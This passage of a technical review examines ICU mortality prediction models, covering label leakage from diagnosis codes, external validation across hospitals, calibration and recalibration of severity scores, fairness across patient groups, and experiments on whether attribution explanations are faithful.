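Using scores as inputs also makes the explanation less informative. SHAP ranked SOFA as the strongest predictor, so a doctor who asks why a patient's risk is high may learn that the SOFA score is high. The doctor then has to check the score's components to find out whether the lungs or the kidneys are responsible.

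### Label leakage and diagnosis codes

Label leakage can make a model look almost perfect when it would be useless at the bedside. The most common source in this field is probably the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes that hospitals assign to each stay, largely for billing. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that coders typically enter the codes after discharge, without recording when doctors made the diagnosis.

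Suppose a patient arrives with abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, the doctor knows only about the pain, but the record a researcher downloads later contains codes for all four. A model trained on those codes can use the one for cardiac arrest to predict the death.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how well diagnostic codes alone predict death. They trained three standard models on 422,534 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, without vital signs, laboratory values or drugs. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.976, and the other two had 0.971 and 0.973. The data covered ordinary wards as well as ICUs, and only 2.0% of the admissions ended in death, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from ICU studies.

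In the logistic regression, the codes that mattered most included cardiac arrest, which multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death, by 113, and palliative care, by 98. In XGBoost, the strongest predictor was a do-not-resuscitate order. A less obvious predictor was a scratched cornea, which ranked 17th in the same model. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that it pointed to survival, because clinicians who take the time to record such a minor problem probably have a stable patient.

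Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, choosing the most cited from each year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs, which the documentation of both databases warns against. The review doesn't show how much the codes improved each study's results, and some codes describe conditions such as diabetes that doctors would have known about on arrival. But a reader can't tell from the published AUROC how much of a model's performance depends on those codes and how much on codes for conditions not yet known on arrival.

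*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, published in the same month as the review, also predicts in-hospital death in MIMIC-IV from patient characteristics and the admission's own diagnosis and procedure codes, which are assigned after discharge. The paper is mainly about how data change over the years, so it doesn't offer a bedside tool, but the performance it tracks still depends on those codes.

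*LeakBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents let leaked variables into the clinical models they build. It cites a model of in-hospital death that had an AUPRC of 0.242 with variables known at admission and 0.444 after leaked variables were added.

Leakage can also come from an input that seems harmless. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its ICU model used the total length of the ICU stay as an input, alongside age and sex. The model was meant to make predictions at 48 hours, when the total length of stay is not yet known. Longer stays were associated with death, so this input leaked information about the outcome. The researchers removed it, excluded diagnosis codes, and replaced all their earlier results.

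Events near death cause similar problems even when they have exact times. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* warns that comfort-care orders and the withdrawal of treatment can directly encode the outcome, so it tests models on data from the first 24 or 48 hours. This cut-off prevents leakage from later events, but the 48-hour window still includes comfort-care orders from the second day. Those orders are legitimate information, but a prediction based on one is of little use to the doctor who has just signed it.

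Leakage especially distorts comparisons with severity scores. It inflates the network's performance but not the score's, because a score's rules fix which values it uses and from which hours. Readable models and feature rankings can help reveal leakage. Ramadan and colleagues could see brain death at the top of a feature ranking, whereas a network judged only by its AUROC would have looked excellent.

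There is no simple way to filter out diagnoses recorded after the time of prediction. Many American records mark whether a condition was present on admission, but coders assign that mark after discharge, as they do the diagnosis codes. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to fix the moment of prediction in advance and use only data the hospital's computer had stored by then. They also want papers to state when each type of variable becomes available.

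### Language models as predictors of death

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can estimate a patient's risk without any training on ICU outcomes. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant on 435 patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom (20%) died. They compared it with an XGBoost model trained on 1,016 other patients from the same three hospitals. Both models received the same 18 facts about each patient, such as pupil reactions, coma scores and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure.

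Kuo and colleagues tried four prompts for the language model. One included examples of earlier patients, all of whom had died, one included an instruction to reason step by step, one included both, and one included neither.

| Model | AUROC | Deaths given a risk of at least 50% | Survivors given a risk below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 58% | 95% |
| GPT-5.3, plain prompt | 0.874 | 97% | 56% |
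| GPT-5.3, examples | 0.861 | 99% | 38% |
| GPT-5.3, reasoning | 0.868 | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-5.3, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 90% | 67% |

The language model ranked patients fairly well given that it hadn't been trained on outcomes from these hospitals. XGBoost ranked them better, but it had the advantage of local training. The study didn't include APACHE, SAPS or SOFA, so it can't show how either model compares with those severity scores.

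Kuo and colleagues didn't test calibration, but their counts show that the language model's risks were much too high. With the prompt that included examples, 85 patients who died and about 216 survivors received a risk of at least 50%. The risks for those 301 patients add up to at least 150 expected deaths, but only 86 patients died in the whole group. The same calculation for the plain prompt gives at least 118 expected deaths. Showing the model only fatal cases may have raised its estimates, since the share of survivors with a risk below 50% fell from 56% with the plain prompt to 38% with the examples.

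The researchers also asked the language model to rank the 18 facts by importance and compared its ranking with XGBoost's SHAP ranking. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The language model ranked the motor part of the coma scale near the top, while SHAP ranked it near the bottom. The motor score overlaps with other signs of coma, so it may have added little to XGBoost's predictions even if it is medically important.

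*Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025) compared GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and R1 with APACHE II on 70 patients. The models sorted patients into low, intermediate and high risk. They put more patients in the high-risk group than APACHE II did, and fewer of those patients died than APACHE II predicted. When the models also received summaries of earlier hospital stays, only Gemini identified a low-risk group. Seventy patients are too few to rank four models, and all four models are now old.

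Letting language models reconsider their answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 preprint in which several language-model agents acted as specialists, reviewed each case and could revise the risk estimate. The researchers tested this system on 1,607 patient encounters from each of two datasets, eICU and ICU-2012, and compared it with a simpler one in which the agents voted once.

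The agents revised their answers in 84% of the eICU cases and 56% of the others, but this didn't clearly improve the AUPRC or the AUROC, which measures how well the predictions separate patients who died from survivors. The average predicted risk rose by 8 percentage points in eICU and 5 in ICU-2012. Of the 761 predictions that crossed the threshold between survival and death, 757 moved toward death. These increases may have corrected first estimates that were too low, but Yesil doesn't compare either estimate with the actual death rate. The extra review also took up to twice as long.

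In their revised written reasons, the agents also listed more evidence for their conclusion (about 1.3 more items per case in eICU) and acknowledged evidence against it less often (a drop of 22 percentage points in the share of cases). A doctor would therefore read a longer and more one-sided argument, although the prediction was no more accurate.

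## Tests in other hospitals, countries and years

Most of the AUROCs reported so far come from the same database that supplied the training data. A hospital elsewhere needs external validation, which tests a model on patients from another hospital, country or period. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration or death in ICU patients. Only 84 (14.7%) tested a model in a different hospital, and the share was 12.5% among the 329 studies that predicted death.

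In those tests the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases, and by 0.391 in the worst, but for a few models it rose, by up to 0.140. DeepSOFA did almost as well in the other hospital, so its loss was smaller than average.

### Why performance changes

One reason is that hospitals measure different things at different times. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, reproduced a widely used LSTM that predicts in-hospital death from the first 48 hours in the ICU. They trained it on MIMIC-III data from Boston (2001–2012) and ran it on 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford (2014–2019). The two hospitals kept quite different records:

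| Measurement | Stays with no value, Boston | Stays with no value, Stanford | Hours with a value (of 48), Boston | Hours with a value (of 48), Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 1.2% | 1% | 43.4 | 20.2 |
| Coma scale, eye opening | 0.9% | 14.3% | 14.8 | 6.7 |
| Glucose | 0.1% | 9.8% | 12.5 | 15.2 |
| Weight | 27% | 4.8% | 1.5 | 45.3 |

Few stays in Boston lacked a coma score, so the network had few examples from which to learn what a missing score means. At Stanford, one stay in seven had no coma score.

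Patients and treatments also differ between hospitals. People aged 70 or over made up 43% of the Boston stays and 37% of the Stanford stays. Two patients with identical measurements can have different risks of dying in hospital if one hospital treats their illness better or transfers dying patients to a hospice.

Simple models also perform worse at other hospitals. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) trained logistic regressions on SAPS II variables at each of ten eICU hospitals and tested each model at the others. The median AUROC was 0.801, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.778 to 0.832. For models from the largest hospital, AUROC typically fell by 0.087 at the other hospitals.

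The mix of patients can change the AUROC even when every predicted risk is correct. For example, a perfectly calibrated model could be used in two hypothetical hospitals, each with half its patients at lower risk and half at higher risk.

| Hospital | Lower risk | Higher risk | Death rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% | 27.5% | 0.78 |
| B | 20% | 35% | 27.5% | 0.59 |

The model is no worse in hospital B. The patients there are just more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

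A higher AUROC in a new hospital can be misleading for the same reason. In *Development and external validation of an explainable machine learning model* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), boosted trees for ICU patients with heart failure had an AUROC of 0.704 in MIMIC-IV and 0.877 in a Chinese hospital. The Chinese group had only 314 patients, 36 of whom died, and Xu and colleagues advise caution. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend also training a model on the new hospital's own data to find out what AUROC is achievable there.

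### Good ranking with the wrong risks

Röösli and colleagues trained a network on data from Boston that had an AUROC of 0.861 there and 0.827 at Stanford. The same kind of network trained at Stanford reached 0.872 there, so the Boston network did modestly worse at Stanford than the local one, by about 0.045.

Calibration suffered more. The Boston network predicted that 7.0% of the Stanford patients would die, and 10.2% did. In Boston it had predicted 10.4%, and 11.6% died. With a cut-off of 50% predicted risk, it flagged only 19% of the Stanford patients who died. After retraining at Stanford, the network still underestimated the risk at every level.

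This could leave the ranking intact because predictions that are all too low can still put the patients in the right order. Halving the risks of the ten invented patients left their AUROC unchanged for the same reason.

Singh and colleagues found a different error. The predicted risks were too extreme, with a median calibration slope of 0.853. When they grouped the hospitals into four regions and trained on 5,000 patients instead of 1,631, the median slope improved to 0.968. The larger samples may explain part of the improvement, because small samples encourage overfitting, but using data from several hospitals probably helped too.

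### Diagnosis sequences from Boston to eICU

In *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted death from the diagnosis codes of a patient's current and earlier ICU admissions, plus age, sex and the time between admissions. They trained five networks on MIMIC-IV, including an LSTM and the Informer, a transformer designed for long sequences. A sixth model combined their predictions.

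| Database | Patients | Died in hospital | Best AUROC | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 9,433, of whom 1,887 for testing | 19.1% | 0.95 | Informer |
| MIMIC-III | 6,279 | 19.6% | 0.858 | Informer |
| eICU | 6,464 | 9.5% | 0.802 | LSTM |

Yan and colleagues call both of the lower rows external tests, but MIMIC-III comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. The two databases overlap between 2008 and 2012, so some patients could be in both. The drop in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.858 therefore occurred within the same hospital. Only the eICU data come from other hospitals, and the best AUROC there was 0.15 lower than in the original test.

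Even the AUROC of 0.802 is somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the model that did best in eICU. A hospital choosing by the MIMIC-IV results would have picked the Informer, which did relatively poorly in eICU. The codes for the current admission also cause label leakage, so these AUROCs don't apply to predictions made at the bedside.

The Informer's predicted risks matched actual death rates well in both Boston databases. In eICU, most models were less well calibrated, particularly for mid-range risks, and the combined model was the best calibrated. Yan and colleagues describe some predictions as compressed, meaning too close together. These overstate low risks and understate high ones.

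The death rate in eICU was also half that in the training data. Unless the diagnoses explain the whole difference, a model fitted to the Boston data would predict too many deaths. Yan and colleagues trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, which they say improves calibration. By the earlier calculation, this should worsen it, turning a true risk of 10% into a predicted risk of about 32%. Their calibration curves for Boston don't show this error, so some later step may have corrected it.

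It is also unclear which patients the model suits. The paper says it covers people with a single ICU admission, but its table of patient characteristics lists only people with two or more.

### From Boston to Amsterdam, Bern and eICU

In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) took an LSTM they had trained on data from Boston (MIMIC-IV) and tested it on three other databases, using only stays of at least 48 hours. The model predicts death in the ICU from 16 inputs: age, a chronic illness index, three categories for the type of admission and 11 hourly variables related to SOFA. They compared the unchanged model with the same model retrained on local data and with a new one trained only on local data.

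| Database | Stays | Died in the ICU (test set) | Unchanged model | Local data only (median) | Boston model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, Boston | 31,160 | 7% | 0.942 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 8,262 | 17% | 0.489 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| eICU | 77,832 | 6.5% | 0.834 | 0.950 | 0.955 |
| HiRID, Bern | 9,150 | 9.3% | 0.868 | 0.971 | 0.986 |

In Amsterdam the unchanged model did no better than chance. Retraining raised its AUROC to 0.974, but the model trained only on Amsterdam data reached 0.963, so nearly all of the improvement came from local data. Starting from the Boston model mattered more for reliability, because it prevented failed training runs. In each of the other three databases, one of the four or five runs from scratch largely failed, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.77.

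Pardo and colleagues attribute the collapse to real differences in patients and measurement, having checked that the variables and units matched. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation. Low blood pressure and coma are signs of danger in any country, and the researchers cite another team's model that kept an AUROC of 0.87 in Amsterdam without retraining.

The scaling of the inputs may also have contributed to the problem. A network receives each measurement relative to an average and a spread. The unchanged model used Boston's averages and spreads, while every retrained model used local ones. When Pardo and colleagues rescaled the inputs and retrained only the final layers, leaving the LSTM layer unchanged, the AUROC in Amsterdam was already 0.926. They didn't test rescaling alone, so it's unclear how much of the problem it would have solved.

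The AUROCs were also high because the task was easy. Pardo and colleagues scored the last 48 hours of each stay, when the survivors were about to leave the unit and the others were about to die. A doctor can't know that a stay has entered its last 48 hours. When the researchers made the prediction 24 hours earlier, the retrained models' AUROCs fell to between 0.82 and 0.91. At 72 hours earlier they were between 0.73 and 0.79, although the model wasn't trained to predict that early.

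Retraining did not fix calibration. The slopes ranged from 2.78 to 3.53, which means that the predictions were strongly compressed. In Boston the slope was 3.53 and the intercept 3.52. If both come from the same regression, as seems likely, the predicted risks translate as follows:

| Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 97% |

Patients with a predicted risk of 30% are three times as likely to die as those with a predicted risk of 20%, but a doctor would probably see little difference between the two predictions. This may be partly because the network was trained with a "focal" loss, which gives little weight to patients whose outcome it already predicts correctly. Once a survivor's predicted risk is down to 10%, lowering it to 1% barely reduces the loss.

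Pardo and colleagues propose recalibrating the output at each hospital with a two-parameter regression fitted to 6 to 12 months of local admissions. They would check it every quarter and refit it if, for example, the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell outside 0.8 to 1.25. The hospital's data team could do this without access to the neural network.

### What a pooled AUROC hides

Reviewers have tried to combine the results of many such studies. *Comparison of Severity of Illness Scores and Artificial Intelligence Models* (Barboi, Tzavelis and Muhammad, 2022) covered 20 studies from before 2021, with 47 machine-learning models. The AUROC ranged from 0.728 to 0.99 for these models and from 0.58 to 0.86 for the severity scores. Nine studies reported calibration and four addressed explanation.

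The two ranges overlap, so the differences within each study are more informative. In their table, the best machine-learning model beat the best score in all 20 studies, by 0.02 to 0.24, with a median of about 0.075. Publication may exaggerate this advantage, because researchers have less reason to write up a new model that does worse than APACHE. At least one comparison is also doubtful, because the table gives a SAPS II result next to ISeeU, whose developers did not run SAPS II on their own patients.

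Barboi and colleagues count seven studies as externally validated, but two of those only compared their model with other published models. The other five tested their models on outside patients. The AUROC rose by 0.05 and 0.09 in the two smallest tests, which had 114 and 200 patients, and fell in the three larger ones. For a German network for heart surgery patients, it fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on 5,989 outside patients, while for the network of Nielsen and colleagues it fell by only 0.02.

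A more recent meta-analysis by Sun and colleagues covers 40 studies published between 2014 and December 2024, with 123 models and 317,028 patients. Its pooled AUROC is 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.86). Logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost were the most common methods, so the pooled AUROC isn't an estimate for deep networks. Most of the studies had no external validation.

The interval from 0.80 to 0.86 describes the uncertainty about the average AUROC of these studies. Results vary between studies, so a hospital can't expect its own AUROC to fall within that interval. If a model scores 0.75 in one hospital and 0.91 in another, the average is also 0.83. Adding more patients in both hospitals would make that average more precise, but it still wouldn't describe how well the model performs in either one.

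Reviewers measure such disagreement, or heterogeneity, with I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. I² was above 99% for both sensitivity and specificity in Sun and colleagues' analysis, and at least 99% for the AUROCs that Barboi and colleagues pooled. Chance explains little of the variation when samples are large, so even modest differences between studies produce a high I².

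A more useful number is τ, the standard deviation of the true AUROC across settings. For the neural networks with outside tests or benchmarks, Barboi and colleagues report a τ² of 0.0043, so τ is about 0.066. If the average AUROC were 0.85, 95% of comparable settings would have a true AUROC between 0.72 and 0.98. Barboi and colleagues conclude that the results can't be generalized and advise clinicians to choose a model tested and updated for their own patients.

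Newer reviews have the same problem. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems* (2026) found only 10 eligible studies and could pool 8 of them. The available databases also limit the evidence. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' review, 70 of the 84 studies with external validation used MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used no other database. A model developed on one and tested successfully on the other has been shown to work only in two sets of American records, most of which are now at least ten years old.

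### How the severity scores age

APACHE, SAPS and SOFA should be tested in the same way, and the older scores often prove poorly calibrated. *Determinants of the calibration of SAPS II and SAPS 3 mortality scores* examined 5,266 patients at 120 centers in 17 European countries. The number of deaths was 0.75 times what SAPS II predicted and 0.91 times what SAPS 3 predicted. This was partly because some items in the scores no longer carried the same risk, including AIDS, for which treatment has improved enormously since 1993. Calibration also varied between centers by much more than chance would explain, so a single correction for Europe would not suit every center.

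In Brazil, the standard SAPS 3 equation predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths in 2013, but ten years later it predicted too many. *External validation of SAPS 3 and MPM0-III scores in 48,816 patients* reported a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 1.00 for the 2013 patients. A special equation for Central and South America was much less accurate, with a ratio of 0.75. Soares, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary validation of a SAPS 3 customized version*, studied 262,198 patients admitted to 177 Brazilian and Uruguayan ICUs in 2022 and 2023. The standard equation predicted 19.0% mortality, but actual mortality was 16.4%, a ratio of 0.86.

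The Brazilian national registry had by then recalibrated SAPS 3 using more than 1.3 million patients. It kept the points and replaced only the equation that converts them to a risk:

Standard: log-odds of death = −32.6659 + 7.3068 × ln(score + 20.5958)

Recalibrated: log-odds of death = −20.9447 + 4.8942 × ln(score + 1)

| SAPS 3 score | Standard risk | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
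| 47 (about average) | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 73.6% | 63.7% |

With the new equation, the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.98. The AUROC stayed at 0.841 because the patients' ranking by predicted risk did not change. The test may not be fully independent. The registry covers about half of Brazil's adult ICUs and includes data from 2023, so some patients could have contributed to both the new equation and the test.

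Recalibration causes problems for hospitals that use the scores to judge their care. The ratio may have fallen from 1.00 to 0.86 partly because ICUs got better at saving patients. The new equation uses the current death rate as the expected rate, so the ratio no longer shows that improvement. Soares and colleagues also warn that the results can no longer be compared with those from registries that use another equation.

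Soares and colleagues describe how the developers of APACHE III adjusted its coefficients repeatedly until performance no longer met expectations, and then built APACHE IV. Developers of neural networks will also have to choose between adjusting a model and replacing it. The Boston results of Yan and colleagues suggest that a network's age matters too, but they tested on patients from earlier years, so the results don't show how fast a network deteriorates after its release.

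### Differences between groups of patients

An average can also hide errors that affect some patients more than others. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, tested APACHE IVa on 122,919 eICU admissions and OASIS on about 43,800 from MIMIC-III. Both scores ranked patients about equally well in all four ethnic groups, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.89 for APACHE IVa and 0.75 to 0.77 for OASIS. Calibration was less even:

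| Observed/expected deaths | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa, eICU | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| OASIS, MIMIC-III | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The scores overestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black patients in eICU and for Hispanic and Black patients in Boston. Recalibrating for all patients together would not close the gap between groups. APACHE IVa's overall ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.75, and scaling its predictions to bring that ratio to 1 would leave Black patients at about 0.89 and White patients at about 1.01.

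This matters most if hospitals use scores to ration care. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some American guidelines proposed using SOFA cut-offs to decide who could get a ventilator. Sarkar and colleagues found that, in several score ranges, Black patients died less often than White patients with similar scores. A cut-off could therefore deny treatment to Black patients who were more likely to survive than their scores implied.

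The cause is uncertain. Sarkar and colleagues doubt that Black and Hispanic patients received better care. They suggest that some patients have abnormal values even when stable, such as high creatinine from chronic kidney disease, so the same score reflects a smaller change from their usual state. There is little evidence for many other populations. In *Validation of intensive care unit predictive scoring systems in West Africans*, Hayfron-Benjamin, Quartey-Papafio and colleagues (2026) note that researchers had not validated the ICU scores in West Africans.

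There is less evidence on neural networks, and it looks different. The LSTM that Röösli and colleagues tested was worse at ranking Black patients by risk of death than White patients, both in Boston and at Stanford, and retraining it at Stanford widened the gap. Yet the retrained network's average predicted risk was closer to the actual death rate for Black patients than for any other group. The Stanford data included only 354 stays by Black patients, with about 33 deaths, so these estimates are rough.

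The pattern was less stable for insurance, which the researchers used as a rough indicator of income. In Boston the network ranked Medicaid patients less accurately than privately insured patients, who had a similar death rate. That difference disappeared at Stanford but returned after retraining. Singh and colleagues saw similar instability in their regressions. The share of deaths that a model missed typically differed by 9 percentage points between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients combined and everyone else, but which group fared worse depended on the pair of hospitals. A fairness check in the hospital that built a model therefore doesn't show that the model will be fair in another hospital that uses it.

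*Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) compared five networks on 43,005 ICU stays. AUROC differed by at most 0.08 between groups defined by ethnicity, sex, age, marital status or insurance. Among patients with blood cancers or metastatic cancer, the largest gap was 0.11.

Groups with higher death rates almost always had lower AUROCs (a correlation of −0.92), and the networks were more accurate for patients under 55 than for older ones. The networks may be unfair to older patients, or those patients may be harder to rank. If most patients in a group are at considerable risk, as in the invented hospital B, they are hard to rank even with a perfect model. Checking calibration within each group would help to separate the two explanations, but Meng and colleagues compared groups only by AUROC.

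## Experiments on whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, plausible if it makes sense to a doctor, and true about the disease if the inputs it highlights affect who dies. It can have one of these properties without the others. *An Interpretable Intensive Care Unit Mortality Risk Calculator* (Ang, Nambiar and colleagues) trained several models on 36,330 MIMIC-III records to predict death within 28 days of leaving the ICU. In its logistic regression, the largest coefficient in absolute value was for a stay in the cardiac surgery recovery unit (−1.176), followed by age (0.586).

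The coefficient is faithful because it is part of the model's calculation. It is also plausible, since many heart operations are planned and surgeons choose patients who are fit enough to survive them. But that doesn't mean the heart surgery unit protects patients, and moving a man with severe pneumonia there would not save him. Shapley values also ranked the unit first in a neural network trained on the same records, but agreement between models doesn't show what causes death.

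With a regression, anyone can check faithfulness by reading the formula. With a deep network, researchers have to test it by experiment.

### Removing the inputs ranked highest

In the most common test, a researcher ranks a patient's inputs with an attribution method, replaces the top few with neutral values, runs the network again, and measures how much worse the prediction gets. If the ranking is faithful, replacing the top inputs should worsen the prediction more than replacing the same number chosen at random.

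The damage can be measured as a loss of accuracy across all patients or as a change in the predicted risk. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, prefer the change in predicted risk because accuracy also depends on which patients died. If a network relies on a misleading pattern, removing that pattern can make it more accurate, so a method that correctly identified the pattern would score poorly if judged by loss of accuracy.

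Measuring the change in risk can also mislead, because opposing effects cancel out. Suppose high lactate raises a patient's predicted risk by 15 percentage points, her youth lowers it by 15, and two minor findings raise it by 3 each. A faithful method ranks lactate and age first, but removing both at once does not change the prediction. A poor method that ranks the two minor findings first changes the prediction by 6 points and so scores higher. Jang and colleagues therefore remove inputs one at a time and add up the size of every change, which gives 30 points for the faithful method and 6 for the poor one.

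A more basic objection is that removing values creates unrealistic patients, such as one with an average systolic pressure and a very low diastolic pressure. The network's prediction may then change because the input is strange, even if the removed value hardly mattered. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by replacing a value with the same patient's nearest other measurement of the same variable. This keeps the patient realistic but may remove too little. If a patient's blood pressure has been 70 for six hours, replacing one reading with its neighbor changes nothing, even if the low pressure strongly affects the prediction.

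Another solution is to remove and retrain. The researcher blanks the top-ranked inputs in both the training and the test data, trains a new network, and measures how much less accurate it is. The new network was trained on records with blanks, so they are no longer unfamiliar. But if the original network relied on systolic pressure, the new one can use diastolic pressure and be just as accurate, which makes a faithful ranking look useless. The test therefore shows which inputs hold information about death that the others lack, which is only indirect evidence about the original network. The position of the blanks also varies from patient to patient, so the new network might learn from that pattern too.

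### Random weights, planted signals and rival methods

In another test, the researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, computes the explanation for the same patient again, and compares it with the original. If the two look alike, the explanation can't have depended much on the training. This could happen with DeepLIFT when the reference is an average patient, because a coma score of 3 is so far from the average that it may stand out whatever the weights are. A method that passes the test may still be unfaithful, because its explanation can change with the weights and misrepresent the network both times.

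Researchers can also create synthetic data in which they choose what determines the outcome, then check whether an attribution method finds this planted signal. Jang and colleagues used two such datasets. Extrmask had a precision score of 0.978 on one and 0.557 on the other, while LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, had 0.949 and 0.944. A method that does well on one synthetic dataset may therefore do poorly on another, or on ICU records. Jang and colleagues also point out that the network may have learned a shortcut instead of the planted signal. A faithful explanation would then show the shortcut and fail the test.

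The simplest check is to apply several methods to one patient. This table uses the small invented network from the explanation of DeepLIFT, with the same patient and a reference patient whose values are normal. The numbers are in log-odds.

| Method | What it measures | Blood pressure | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small further change, per unit | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Removing one input | Fall when that value becomes normal | 0.5 | 2.0 |
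| DeepLIFT | Share of the difference from the reference | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Shapley value | Average contribution over all orders | 0.25 | 1.75 |

The four methods give blood pressure between an eighth and a third of the total because they measure different things, not because any of them was applied wrongly. All four rank lactate first here, but with hundreds of inputs, differences of this size could easily change the top five. When methods disagree, the explanation depends on which one is used. Agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because two methods may share the same unsuitable reference.

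### Eleven attribution methods on MIMIC-IV

Meng and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons on ICU deaths, using remove-and-retrain. Their five networks predicted in-hospital death from the first 24 hours of a stay. AutoInt used summaries of the day and had an AUROC of 0.901. The other four used hourly data: an LSTM (0.938), a temporal convolutional network or TCN (0.928), a transformer (0.939), and IMV-LSTM (0.955), which has attention over both hours and variables. The hourly networks had 3,936 inputs, from 164 variables in each of 24 hours. These inputs included flags for 33 other illnesses, taken from diagnosis codes, so label leakage may have inflated the AUROCs.

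The researchers tested 11 attribution methods, the attention weights of IMV-LSTM, and a random ranking. They blanked the top 10% of inputs, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, retraining the network each time. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average AUROC over all levels of removal. A lower value is better because it means the network predicted worse without the inputs ranked highest.

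| Ranking | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Attention weights | – | – | – | 0.892 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.883 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
| Feature ablation | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| ArchDetect | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.805 |

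ArchDetect did best on every network. It starts from a reference patient, inserts one of the real patient's values, and squares the change in the prediction per unit of input. Squaring removes the sign, so the result can't show whether the value raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Shapley sampling did no better than chance. The theorem supporting Shapley values applies to exact values, but estimates from a sample of the possible input orders are probably very noisy with 3,936 inputs. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were also hardly better than chance on the TCN, so a method that works on one network may fail on another.

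Details of the set-up may explain part of the ranking. ArchDetect used a reference patient made of zeros, while the default for the other methods was one made of random numbers. Feature ablation and occlusion both replace inputs with reference values, but on the transformer occlusion scored 0.917, about the same as random, and feature ablation scored 0.792. A hospital can't conclude from this ranking that ArchDetect would explain its own model most faithfully.

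Meng and colleagues also checked whether ArchDetect's results made sense by comparing them across networks. Any two networks shared at least 40 of their 50 most important variables. Meng and colleagues regard such overlap as necessary, on the grounds that there is only one true set of important variables. Overlap would be a reasonable test of whether the results are true of the disease, but two networks can rely on different variables, and a faithful method should then show the difference. Lactate, for example, was in the top 50 for IMV-LSTM and for none of the other four.

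Of the 37 variables used in six severity scores, including SAPS II and SOFA, 26 were among the top 50 variables for at least one network. Together, the top-50 lists contained 65 of the 164 variables, so we would expect about 15 matches by chance. The overlap is good evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful.

The fairness part of the study used the same attributions. Age, gender, ethnicity, insurance and marital status all influenced the predictions. Ethnicity ranked higher as an input for White patients than for other groups, gender ranked higher for men, and age ranked higher for people of 78 or over. Meng and colleagues interpret these differences as unequal reliance on these traits, but they could also be partly an artifact of how the groups were numbered. Ethnicity and gender are each a single input, and "White" and "male" come last alphabetically.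 If the researchers numbered the groups in that order, these two would be furthest from a reference of zero, and several of the methods give larger scores to values far from the reference.

They also found that the traits a network relied on most had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups when they measured reliance with DeepLIFT and a variant of it. Age was the most important trait, and one age group had the lowest AUROC. But the comparison has only five data points, and the other attribution methods showed no clear pattern.

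In the treatment data, Black patients were less likely than others to receive breathing support, and received it for less time on average. Meng and colleagues say they can't tell how much of this difference is due to discrimination and how much to medical reasons. A network trained on these records could learn the difference in care as if it were a difference in risk. A faithful explanation would then show ethnicity as a predictor, but not why it predicts death.

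### The dispute over attention weights

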